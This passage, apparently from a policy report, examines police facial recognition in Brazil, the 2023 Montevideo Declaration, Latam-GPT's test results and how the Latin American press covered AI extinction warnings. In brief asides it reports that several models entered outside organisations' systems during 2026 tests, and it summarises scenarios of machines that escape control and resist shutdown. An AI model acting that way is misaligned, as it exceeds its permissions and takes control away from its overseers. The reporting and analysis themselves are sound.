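The Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva set out the idea of algorithmic racism in his 2022 book *Racismo algorítmico*. Almeida, introducing an interview with him, calls the book one of the first systematic critiques of the subject in Brazil. Silva argues that in a world already shaped by white supremacy, technologies and people's ideas about them help to rank people by race, so that minoritised groups have less standing, have fewer resources and face more violence. Algorithmic racism thus occurs when automated systems and the institutions that use them produce or deepen racial inequality.

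In the narrower, statistical sense, a face-matching system is biased if it makes mistakes more often for one group than for another. Brazilian critics often cite MIT Media Lab research as evidence of such bias. Miguel (2026) reports the research's error rates in the newspaper column *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* as up to 34.7% for Black women and under 1% for white men. But the researchers tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, which is a different task from finding a fugitive.

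In 2019 NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms. Many of them falsely matched people from some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times more often than people from others, though the gaps were much smaller for some of the most accurate. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, a centre for security studies at Candido Mendes University in Rio de Janeiro, told Brazil's Congress in September 2025 that studies from that year still found such biases (*Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*).

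Even a system that is equally accurate for every group can deepen racial inequality, depending on where the police use it and on whom. Rio's military police first tried facial recognition at the Maracanã stadium and Santos Dumont airport in 2019. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, they cited violence in the favela of Jacarezinho in a 2022 document as a reason to begin a wider expansion there. A police raid had killed 28 people in Jacarezinho the year before. Residents have as much interest as anyone in seeing murderers caught, but they will also face more false alerts than people in richer districts without cameras, however well the software works.

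The police also bring their existing habits to the new system. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that 63% of the people police stop in Rio are Black, in a city where roughly half the residents are.

### A million faces

Suppose that cameras at a carnival scan a million faces, 100 of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of those and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else. The police then get 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is right. False alerts outnumber true ones despite the low error rate because so few of the people scanned are wanted.

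Now divide the crowd into two groups, A and B. The table gives the false alerts for each group under three assumptions.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers scanned, 0.1% falsely matched in both | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Equal numbers scanned, 0.3% falsely matched in group B | 500 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Group B scanned three times as often, 0.1% falsely matched in both | 250 | 750 | 75% |

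Raising group B's false-match rate to 0.3% doubles the total to about 2,000 false alerts, three quarters of them for people in group B. Group B would also receive three quarters of the false alerts if the software were equally accurate for both groups but police did three quarters of their scanning on group B. An auditor who compared only error rates would find the difference in accuracy but miss the difference in scanning.

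Brasil de Fato reported that cameras at the 2019 Micareta, an out-of-season carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, captured the faces of more than 1.3 million people and produced 903 alerts. From these alerts, police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests. The outlet said more than 96% of the alerts led to nothing, apparently by adding the warrants to the arrests. If the arrests were among the 18 warrants, the share was 98%.

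The false-match rate in Feira de Santana was at most 0.07%, lower than in the example, but almost all the alerts were still useless. Some may have been correct matches with people who left before the police reached them. A false alert does not always hurt somebody, because an officer can compare the two photographs and dismiss it. The harm depends largely on what the police do between the alert and the arrest.

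### Who gets arrested

The best-known statistic about facial recognition in Brazil is that about 90% of the people arrested through its use are Black. It comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network that monitored four states in 2019 and counted 151 arrests. Brasil de Fato reports that 51.7% of the arrests were in Bahia and 37.1% in Rio de Janeiro, with the rest in Santa Catarina and Paraíba.

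The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil* reports that the network knew the person's race, from records or photographs, in only 42 of the 151 cases. About 38 of those 42 people (90%) were Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics combines people recorded as *preta* (black) and *parda* (brown). Because the race of the others is unknown, the share among all 151 could in principle be anything from 25% to 97%. About four fifths of Bahia's residents are Black, and if arrests in each of the four states had matched its population, roughly two thirds of those arrested would have been Black. The 90% share therefore suggests a real disparity, but a smaller one than many readers will assume, and it is based on only 42 people.

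The Rio Times also wrote that police had arrested the 151 people "without reason", which misreads the study. The network counted arrests made with facial recognition, and many of these people presumably had valid warrants against them. If past policing has filled the wanted list with young Black men, cameras will lead police to them even if every match is correct. The 90% figure is evidence of algorithmic racism in Silva's sense, but it does not measure the software's accuracy.

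CESeC's monitoring project, O Panóptico, found 184 arrests made using facial recognition in 2019, over 90% of them of Black people, and 509 between 2019 and 2022. Nunes said in Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* that the true number was much higher than his team could track. By the time of that report, the project had also found 195 deployments, with at least one in every Brazilian state. By April 2025 there were at least 376 active projects, and that September Nunes told Congress there were 442, with 87 million people potentially under surveillance. That is about 40% of the population, though not all of them will pass a camera. Some of the increase in deployments may come from better counting.

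The figure of 376 comes from *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, a study by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which The Brasilians describes in English in *Risks of Facial Recognition Technologies*. The study includes the case of João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a young Black man whom police pulled out of the crowd at a football final in Aracaju in April 2024. They searched and questioned him before telling him that the stadium's system had mistaken him for a fugitive. After he complained on social media, the state of Sergipe suspended the technology. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), the study also found signs that over half of police stops based on a face match were mistaken. The figures from São Paulo are far lower.

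### Smart Sampa

In 2023, a judge suspended the tender for 20,000 cameras for Smart Sampa, São Paulo's facial recognition programme, over concerns about data protection and racial bias. The state's Court of Justice then let it go ahead, with the auction set for 26 May, as Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported. The court reasoned that there was "no substantiated evidence" that the cameras would worsen social and racial discrimination, as quoted in Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*.

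The city government, the Prefeitura de São Paulo, has since published two sets of results. *Relatório de Transparência* covers 21 November 2024 to 21 May 2025, and *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the following six months.

| | First six months | Second six months |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped after an alert | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
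| Taken to a police station and released | 82 | 129 |
| of these, because the warrant was no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| because of errors in the records | 6 | 5 |
| because of a false face match | 23 | 36 |

Over the year, police took 211 people to a station and then released them, about 8% of everyone they stopped. False matches account for 59 of these, or 2.3% of stops. This is much better than one correct alert in twelve, mainly because a municipal guard checks each alert before anyone sends a patrol, comparing the two faces, looking at the video and confirming that the warrant is still active. The city's figures cover stops rather than alerts, so outsiders can tell how often the software's mistakes get past the guard, but not how often it makes them.

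In February 2025, the city raised the similarity needed for an alert from 90% to 92%. It recorded 17 false matches before the change and six in the rest of the first period, and credited the new threshold for the drop. The number rose to 36 in the second period. By then, the list of wanted faces had grown from about 80,000 to 172,000, and the network from 21,310 cameras to 40,000. City officials acknowledge that a longer list makes chance resemblances more likely. The threshold may therefore need to rise as the list grows.

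The city also says that nobody was arrested because of a false match, which is true only if "arrested" excludes driving people to a police station and holding them until an officer has checked their fingerprints.

These figures cannot show whether the software is worse at recognising Black people. The city gives no colour for 49% of the people arrested in the second period. Of those whose colour is recorded, 58% were Black, compared with about 43% of the city's population. Colour is missing for 27 of the 36 people falsely matched, and the other nine entries may be misleading because the city takes colour from the arrest warrant, which describes the fugitive rather than the person mistaken for them. Measuring the bias properly would require testing the software on the faces of many people whose identity and colour are known.

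In 141 of the 211 cases in which police took someone in and then released them, the face match was correct but the warrant was invalid. A court had lifted the warrant, but nobody had removed it from the national database. Half of these warrants were for unpaid maintenance, usually child support, for which Brazilian courts can jail a debtor.

Miguel describes one man caught this way, whom police arrested at a public health clinic on a 2018 warrant although he was already serving his sentence outside prison. The city celebrated the capture on its YouTube channel, and colleagues saw the video while he was applying for a job as a driver. A judge discovered the mistake at a hearing the day after the arrest. State lawyers blamed the national database and said the officers had merely acted on Smart Sampa's alert. The São Paulo Court of Justice nevertheless held the state liable and awarded him R$5,000.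 It considered the exposure on YouTube serious but gave little weight to his time in custody.

Facial recognition software with no errors would still have led police to this man. His case also casts some doubt on the city's count of 141 people with invalid warrants, which covers only those whom police released at the station. He stayed in custody until he saw a judge. If the city recorded others like him as successful arrests, its total of mistakes is too low.

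Holding so much data also creates a risk of leaks. Bolina (2026) reported in November that two leaks had exposed data from the Smart Sampa programme, in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP*.

### The police case and the reply

Police and city officials defend the cameras mainly by citing how many people they help catch. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) describes a "prisonometer" outside the Smart Sampa control room that keeps a running total. By October 2026, the programme had sent 3,629 fugitives back to prison and helped with 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. In the second six months of published results, the fugitives included 113 people wanted for robbery, 38 for homicide and 28 for rape, including the rape of children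 and others unable to consent. A month later, the city announced that the cameras had also helped find 300 missing people (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital*).

*Facial Recognition*, a 2026 article by authors from Rio's military police, found that the technology was 309 times better than traditional stops at capturing fugitives. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because officers on ordinary patrol stop many people they have no reason to think are wanted, and almost any method that starts from a list of fugitives would do better. Still, it supports the claim that the cameras find wanted people efficiently. The article calls for improvements to the technology, the databases and the way commanders deploy officers.

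Critics answer that catching fugitives does not necessarily reduce crime. Nunes told Congress about a study that found no significant change in crime from Smart Sampa. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that adopts a policy with the change over the same period in places that do not. This is a better test than the prisonometer, because crime may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to cameras. But a finding of no significant change can also mean that the effect was too small to detect in the data.

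The other objection is cost. Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, and Bahia has spent R$600 million on facial recognition since 2019, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*. Smart Sampa's spending works out to about R$50,000 for each of the 1,198 fugitives arrested in the second half of the 2025 reporting year. This overstates the cost per arrest, because the same cameras also help police with stolen vehicles and investigations. Some residents would probably accept even R$50,000 to arrest a murderer, but fewer would accept it to arrest a father who is behind on child maintenance.

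São Paulo's city government says that 91% of residents approve of Smart Sampa (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Jornal francês Le Monde projeta tecnologia do Smart Sampa em cenário internacional*). Such support matters in a democracy, but most of those residents will never have to prove at a police station that the system misidentified them.

### From false arrests to catastrophe

Silva, the computer scientist Nina da Hora, and the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") provide some of the most concrete Brazilian examples for the displacement claim. Their work did not begin as a response to the pause letter, since Silva's book and the campaign's guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Moreira, 2022), both came out the year before it. But it supports an argument about priorities because, unlike extinction,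 the harm has already happened, its victims can be identified, and a government could prevent more of it immediately by switching off the cameras.

Such cases can also make the phrase "loss of control" sound odd. To a man whom police have searched because of a false match, the automated system was already out of control, because he could neither see nor challenge it. But Sergipe's government was able to suspend its system within days of Bastos's complaint. He lacked a way to hold the police to account, which is a different problem from a system that nobody can stop.

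The argument for putting police facial recognition ahead of catastrophic risk is weak if it rests on numbers. In one year, São Paulo, a city of more than 11 million people, recorded 59 false matches that led to a trip to the police station, and a catastrophe could kill far more people than that. Critics have other reasons for putting police cameras first. The state itself inflicts the harm, which probably falls most on the people police already treat worst. Anyone who walks past one of the 50,000 cameras also loses some privacy, even if the police never stop them.

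The campaign wants a ban rather than better software. In 2023, some 50 organisations signed a letter against police facial recognition, arguing that it aggravates racist practices, and the campaign pointed to abusive and opaque use in a country with the world's third-largest prison population (Brasil de Fato, 2023). The demand makes sense if the problem is algorithmic racism and not only statistical bias, because more accurate cameras would still watch the same neighbourhoods for people on the same lists. A ban is harder to defend when the technology is used to find missing children, because a false match then does much less harm.

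The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would prohibit live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people, recapture fugitives and serve arrest warrants, which are Smart Sampa's main uses.

### Rival causes or the same failure?

There is little evidence that police cameras and work on catastrophic risk draw on the same funds. São Paulo pays for its Smart Sampa cameras with public security funds, and nobody has proposed spending those on tests of frontier models. But examining police cameras and addressing catastrophic risk could require the same people, since Brazil has few lawyers and engineers who can examine an AI system.

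The 2023 ruling on Smart Sampa raised the question of who has to prove what before a system goes into use, which also divides people over frontier AI. The court let the tender proceed because opponents had no evidence that the cameras would worsen discrimination, though they could hardly have had any before the system existed. The city could have been required to test the software first on volunteers of different skin colours and publish the error rates. Instead, it found out about false matches when guards brought the wrong people to police stations. People who want developers to test frontier models before release also object to discovering failures only after a system is in use.

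Responsibility is also hard to assign in both cases. In the compensation case, state lawyers blamed the database, but the courts that supply its data were not on trial. The city collects and publishes evidence about its own mistakes, much as AI companies do about theirs. The Federal Public Defender's Office and CESeC have called for independent audits of facial recognition, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are an early attempt at something similar for frontier models.

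The comparison between facial recognition and frontier models has limits. Engineers can measure a false-match rate, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would resist shutdown in conditions its developers never tried. Police can correct a false match within hours, although a court may not be able to restore a job someone lost because of it. A good test might be enough to keep a dangerous model off the market, but no test of the cameras can settle whether police should use them in Jacarezinho. That is a decision about policing, and people could reasonably oppose it even if the software never made a mistake.

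A public body able to audit Smart Sampa would need different specialists to examine a frontier model, but similar legal powers, such as access to the system, the right to publish its findings and the authority to suspend use. Brazil could give a regulator those powers over police cameras now, without first settling the debate over extinction risk.

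## What Latin American machine learning researchers have said together

Latin American machine learning researchers have issued one well-known joint statement about AI, the Montevideo Declaration, which they presented in that city in 2023. Government ministers adopted a different text with the same name in October 2024. The researchers finished their declaration before the pause letter existed, although some readers have taken it for the region's answer to that letter.

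### A declaration from a conference

Khipu is a conference where Latin American students and researchers study current machine learning with visiting specialists. The Deep Learning Indaba, a similar event in Africa, inspired its organisers. The second edition ran from 6 to 10 March 2023 at the University of the Republic in Montevideo and drew more than 300 people, according to Mediabanco. Attendance was free, and sponsors paid the whole cost of about $267,000. The speakers included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Apple and universities in Córdoba and Buenos Aires.

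A few days before the meeting, the organisers asked participants why Latin American cultural diversity matters for AI, and received answers from 13 countries in the region. Most respondents stressed that Latin Americans are culturally diverse and generate data for AI but have too small a part in developing it. Khipu's report on the meeting, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, describes this survey as the motivation for the declaration. Participants presented the text on 10 March at the closing ceremony, where the speakers included Nina da Hora, a critic of police facial recognition.

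Counts of the signatories differ. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), the Argentine digital-rights group, reported four days after the ceremony that more than 100 specialists supported the declaration. Khipu later reported that over 200 participants wrote and signed it. The number probably grew, because the organisers kept the declaration open for signatures, and Khipu's page for its 2025 meeting still linked to a form for signing. But that page and the one for the 2027 meeting both give the figure as "more than 100", so the organisers may never have updated it.

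The signatories include Federico Lecumberry of the host university, Luciana Benotti from Córdoba and Sandra Avila from Campinas in Brazil. Some do not build AI systems, including Paola Ricaurte, a theorist of data and coloniality, and Beatriz Busaniche, the president of Vía Libre. Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell and Moshe Vardi, three famous researchers from the United States, also signed.

### What the researchers asked for

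The declaration is about a page long. The signatories acknowledge both AI's productive potential and the risks of letting it grow without reflection. They want developers to assess and reduce risks while designing a system. They also want ways to prevent harm, detect it early and "even suspend" the deployment of technologies with unacceptable risks. They propose standards for classifying systems by risk, so that governments can protect the public without blocking useful technology.

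The declaration does not define an unacceptable risk or specify who should judge it, so both São Paulo's officials and the campaigners against the city's cameras could sign it. Vía Libre's article gives facial recognition in public places as an example of a dangerous use, but the declaration does not mention it.

The signatories also ask developers to be honest about the limits of AI, without exaggerating what it can do or making empty promises. This was good advice in March 2023, when companies were rushing to sell chatbots that confidently invented facts. The declaration does not cover developers misleading the public by understating what a model can do, which has since become a more serious concern.

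The researchers say that higher productivity should lead directly to better jobs and working conditions, especially for the most vulnerable people. Prebisch had similarly asked who keeps the gains from technical progress. The declaration does not suggest a tax, a bargaining right or any other means of sharing those gains. Fernando Schapachnik, a signatory from the University of Buenos Aires, told Massare that the debate over whether these systems are truly intelligent is no longer relevant, because employers can replace people with something merely good enough. He can therefore worry about jobs without claiming, as some critics of catastrophe talk do, that AI is overrated.

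In the best-known passage, the researchers say they want AI for the region to be created "for and with" Latin Americans, who should take part in research and development and not merely supply raw data or low-paid manual annotation. They also call it essential to strengthen Latin American countries' sovereignty over strategic and regulatory questions about AI. The only means they name is training people to the highest level, as Khipu does, and they do not mention computing power. Training may also help people leave, since most countries in the region already lose more AI specialists than they gain.

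### Why it was not a reply to the pause letter

The declaration predates the pause letter and so could not have been a response to it, although Massare, in the May 2023 issue of *Le Monde diplomatique*'s Southern Cone edition, described the declaration as both a response to the letter headed by Elon Musk and a Latin American position on it. The researchers presented their text on 10 March, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The pause letter is dated 22 March, and Kahn (2023) reported on it in *Fortune* on 29 March.

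The mistake makes the researchers' silence about human extinction look like a decision to reject the warning. The signatures are also evidence against that reading, since Russell and Vardi, who had already supported the declaration, are listed among the prominent signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). They evidently saw no conflict between the two texts, which differ mainly in emphasis and in what would be stopped under each.

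| | Researchers' declaration | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Workers, vulnerable groups, Latin American cultures | Society and humanity as a whole |
| From what | Stereotyping, inequality, unemployment, environmental damage | Propaganda, job losses, non-human minds, loss of control |
| Who should act | Developers and Latin American governments | All AI laboratories, outside experts and governments |
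| What they might halt | Deployment of systems with unacceptable risks | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

The last difference is the most important because the declaration asks for something Latin American governments could do. Peru's government, for example, can forbid hospitals to use a system, but it cannot stop a company in California from training one. However, suspending deployment does not protect against a model that causes harm before release, as several did in 2026 when they entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

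Massare also thought the two groups agreed about the dangers of developing general-purpose AI without control. The declaration does not discuss general-purpose AI, but Benotti's comments to him come closer to the pause letter. She said researchers working with deep neural networks sometimes cannot explain an error. She also criticised OpenAI for releasing successive versions of ChatGPT and leaving society to find the faults. The pause letter's signatories likewise complained that developers could not understand or reliably control their own systems. Benotti therefore accepts part of the argument about loss of control, though she did not predict a catastrophe.

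### What the ministers kept

Massare found that the declaration drew no immediate political response. Five months later, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean used two passages from it in their *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), crediting the researchers in footnotes. They copied the passage on raw data and annotation almost word for word, adding a reference to national and regional priorities. In the other passage, the researchers ask that AI respect cultural and other differences and not reinforce stereotypes or deepen inequality.

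The ministers agreed to begin analysing whether new laws were needed, but did not adopt the proposal to suspend technologies with unacceptable risks. They prioritised monitoring AI's effects on work and considering protection where it proved justified, which is weaker than requiring productivity gains to improve people's jobs. They also wrote of "autonomy and independence" in decisions about AI where the researchers had written of sovereignty. The omission of suspension matters more than this change of wording, since a country that decides independently which technology to permit has much of what sovereignty means here.

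Parlatino, the regional legislators' assembly, used similar language the following year. Its *Declaracion sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) asked that AI improve working conditions, job quality and productivity, "with special attention to the most vulnerable populations". The resemblance suggests that the legislators, too, had read the researchers' text. But they listed productivity as one more benefit, while the researchers had treated it as a gain that employers should share.

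### Since 2023

Khipu met again in Santiago in March 2025, with more than 800 people, according to Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration in artificial intelligence* (2025). The meeting does not seem to have produced a new declaration. The organisers presented the 2023 text again on their page without additions, although by then ChatGPT was more than two years old and governments had held international summits on frontier safety. Google was one of the main sponsors that year. Critics therefore have reason to ask whether a conference that depends on technology companies can speak freely about them, though the 2023 call for sovereignty did not favour Google.

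Individual signatories have been more specific. In July 2026, *SciDev.Net* asked Lecumberry, who sits on Khipu's steering committee, and Benotti about a declaration that more than 20 governments had just approved at a summit in Santo Domingo (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026)). Neither had attended. Lecumberry called AI a geopolitical issue and noted that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. He welcomed its plan for a regional group of specialists on disinformation because he considers fake news a danger to democracy.

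Benotti said there is no mathematical way to tell true from false information in the output of generative models, and that nobody working in AI knows how to solve this. That is a fair description of the output alone, but a system can check many claims against outside sources. She also warned that schools and media that adopt AI carelessly could make thinking more uniform and erase the region's historical memory. She said AI was already making it harder for technology graduates to find junior jobs, while experienced workers faced pressure to produce more.

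Some evidence now supports her worry about uniformity. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared three search engines with four AI assistants on about 1,900 recent events in nine countries. The assistants drew on less local and less diverse news, and in some settings worsened existing inequalities between sources. These findings concern what people are likely to read, and don't yet show an effect on what they think or remember.

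Neither researcher mentions loss of control in their published comments. But the reporter was asking about an agreement on ethics and disinformation, so the omission is weak evidence of their views on loss of control.

### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the most ambitious attempt so far to do what the declaration asked, with Latin Americans building a model as well as supplying its data. CENIA coordinated the work of nearly 200 specialists in eight countries, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. President Gabriel Boric led the launch in February 2026, and CENIA released the model for download on 1 June.

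The developers further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on regional text, then on examples of instructions and good answers. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training.) The regional text contained about 297 billion tokens, or word fragments, from 20 countries, according to the model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That is about 2% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reported that the regional text included court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia. Meta's licence still governs how anyone may use the resulting model.

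The project cost $550,000, funded mostly by CENIA and CAF, the regional development bank (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). The developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, according to Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America*, and planned further training on a supercomputer in northern Chile costing up to $5 million. The low price supports Benotti's view that adapting a foreign model is affordable.

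CENIA published no test results with the model, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo ran his own tests in Spanish. He compared the model with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 and two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (*What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, 2026). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
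| Regional culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Regional culture (Trueque) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scores slightly higher than Llama on knowledge of the region but has lost a good deal of general ability. Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material erodes a model's earlier skills, though he cannot confirm this without an intermediate version that CENIA has not released. The CHOCLO test comes from the same project as the model, so its questions may favour the kind of text the developers collected. On Trueque, a smaller test with human-reviewed questions, Gemma easily outscores Latam-GPT despite having fewer than half as many parameters.

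The cultural gap that worried the declaration's signatories is nonetheless real. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 88% on Spanish-language questions about Spain but 81.5% on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models. Araujo suggests that the region's data may outlast any model trained on it, because developers can reuse the data to improve each new generation of models.

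No safety evaluation of Latam-GPT seems to be public. Its developers warn on the model card that the model may produce false or biased answers, and advise against using it in health, education or justice without further controls. They leave the filters and evaluations for each application to whoever deploys the model. CENIA had promised a technical report, which may fill part of the gap. The 2023 declaration, by contrast, called for risk assessment during design.

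Latam-GPT is worth testing because CENIA built it from the base version of Llama, which lacks the training Meta gave its own chat version to refuse many dangerous requests. Any refusals have to come from CENIA's own examples, which the model card says are meant to make the model more useful and better at conversation and following instructions. The catastrophic risk is probably very small, because anyone has been able to download Llama 3.1 since 2024 and Latam-GPT is weaker at most general tasks. A ministry that wants to use Latam-GPT to answer benefit claims has more reason to worry, because nobody has published how often it gives worse answers to, say, Quechua speakers than to people in Santiago.

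### What signatures reveal about beliefs

A signature shows that a person was willing to support a text in public, but not which sentence persuaded them or what they think about matters the text leaves out. Russell, for example, had published a book in 2019 on the problem of controlling advanced AI, and he signed a declaration that never mentions it. Other signatories may think that problem is fanciful. People who disagreed with the declaration or never heard of it left no record.

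No survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Latin America's AI researchers about catastrophic risk, though one would be better evidence. Khipu's 2023 questionnaire was about cultural diversity and went only to people attending its conference. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest international survey later that year, with 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts recruited people who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal, where Latin Americans are scarce. Khipu expects to bring several hundred researchers and students to São Paulo in April 2027, and could ask them about catastrophic risk.

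## How the region's press received the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

Latin American newspapers and websites reported the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement within days of their release, often using text translated from foreign news agencies and newspapers. Their readers learned much more about the fears of Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton than about the views of researchers in their own countries.

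### Twelve pieces from five countries

Twelve pieces from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico give an idea of the range of coverage. They were hand-picked, and nine come from Argentina and Brazil, so they are not a representative sample of the region's press. The classification below is based mainly on headlines and openings, which are all that many readers see.

Most of the twelve are news stories that relay the warning. The pause letter asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems, but the Argentine business daily El Cronista reported that Musk and a thousand specialists wanted OpenAI to stop updating ChatGPT for six months. In another headline, the newspaper said Musk was predicting the next world catastrophe. El Cronista covered the extinction statement by running a *Financial Times* story.

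El Mercurio de Antofagasta (2023), a regional paper in northern Chile, used agency copy that named Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the head of a Spanish institute among the signatories. In Mexico, Plaza de Armas led its story on the extinction statement with the company heads who had signed it. The Colombian radio station Radiónica republished an AFP explainer, Boyle's *¿La inteligencia artificial podría acabar con la humanidad?* It explained that most scenarios for human extinction begin with machines that surpass people, escape control and resist being switched off, and added that such machines did not yet exist. In Peru, the television channel Latina ran Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*.

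In Brazil, Crusoé asked in the headline of *Inteligência artificial* whether AI was a threat to humanity. Folha de S.Paulo took its story on the pause letter from BBC News Brasil, according to a list of headlines compiled by Ribeiro (2024) in *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG)*. Romani (2023) interviewed three local researchers for O Estado de S. Paulo, and O Globo interviewed one at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro a week after the letter became news. Of the two opinion columns, La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial, una amenaza existencial para la humanidad*, from Argentina, accepted the warning outright, while Pestana (2023) mocked it in Brazil's Correio Braziliense.

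| Outlet | Kind of piece | Leading voices | Treatment of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Cronista, Argentina | News on the letter | Musk and other signatories | Relays it |
| El Cronista, Argentina | News on the letter | Musk | Relays it |
| El Cronista, Argentina | *Financial Times* story on the statement | Company heads, Hinton, Bengio | Relays it |
| La Nación, Argentina | Column | The columnist | Accepts it |
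| O Estado de S. Paulo, Brazil | News on the letter | Three Brazilian researchers | Doubts that a pause would work |
| Folha de S.Paulo, Brazil | BBC story on the letter | The signatories | Relays it |
| O Globo, Brazil | Interview | A Brazilian researcher | Turns to companies' conduct |
| Crusoé, Brazil | News on the letter | Musk and other signatories | Relays it as a question |
| Correio Braziliense, Brazil | Column | The columnist | Mocks it |
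| El Mercurio de Antofagasta, Chile | Agency story on the letter | Bengio, Russell | Relays it |
| Radiónica, Colombia | AFP explainer | Bengio | Explains it |
| Plaza de Armas, Mexico | News on the statement | Company heads, Hinton | Relays it |

Eight of the twelve pieces relay or explain the warning, and all eight lead with foreign experts or executives. At least four of those eight come from foreign news organizations. Only two pieces, both Brazilian, lead with researchers from the region. None leads with inequality or jobs, although both concern many of the region's academics.

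The researchers Romani interviewed doubted that a pause would work more than they doubted that AI was dangerous. Reinaldo Bianchi of the FEI university centre pointed out that nobody had paused the development of nuclear weapons. He expected companies and great powers to keep building AI for profit and out of fear that a rival would do it first. Anderson Soares of the Federal University of Goiás doubted that China would stop, and compared the request to asking Microsoft to stop developing Windows in the 1990s. Fernando Osório of the University of São Paulo likened the letter to attempts to ban chemical weapons and killer robots, and asked how anyone could guarantee compliance.

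They were right about the pause, since no leading laboratory stopped. Bianchi's account of rivals who dare not stop is also close to the signatories' complaint about an out-of-control race. But bans have a better record than Osório's comparison suggests. By July 2023, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

The researcher in O Globo, who coordinates a media laboratory, said that Silicon Valley had turned social life into a laboratory and that people could not repeat with AI what they had done with social networks. She defended the precautionary principle used in environmental policy, which means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The pause letter's signatories wanted the same kind of caution.

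### A column for world government

On 17 June 2023, the La Nación columnist, a veteran of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for democratic world institutions, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the greatest of the existential threats facing humanity. He begins by asking which prophecy would have seemed more utopian thirty years ago: the electronic network that people now trust with every decision from the way home to the choice of a partner, or a still nonexistent world parliament that would legislate on nuclear proliferation and technology.

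The columnist sees two ways AGI could lead to disaster. If people lose control of it, they will depend on an entity that regards them as they regard ants. If they keep control, knowledge about weapons of mass destruction will spread until it reaches somebody willing to use it. He compares that person to Herostratus, who burned down the temple of Artemis, and suggests it could be North Korea's regime, Iran's ayatollahs, terrorists, corporations or either of the two great powers. He argues that some 200 sovereign states that each put their own aims first cannot manage either danger. He concludes that humanity needs democratic institutions above the nation state, and fears that it may already be too late.

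His two dangers correspond to loss of control and misuse, and competition between states makes both harder to manage. But he doesn't explain why AGI would see people as ants, or how a world parliament would find and stop a dangerous training run. He wanted world government long before ChatGPT. He recalls that federalists used to say it would take a Martian invasion to make people see themselves as one community, and he now presents AI as that invasion.

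He may still be right, but that history is a reason to ask whether the problem requires a world government. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear material without sharing a government. A world government would also bring its own existential risk, permanent dictatorship.

The column does not mention Latin America. The author writes as a citizen of the world and never considers how much influence Argentines would have in his parliament, where they would hold about one seat in 175 if seats followed population.

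### Mockery and suspicion

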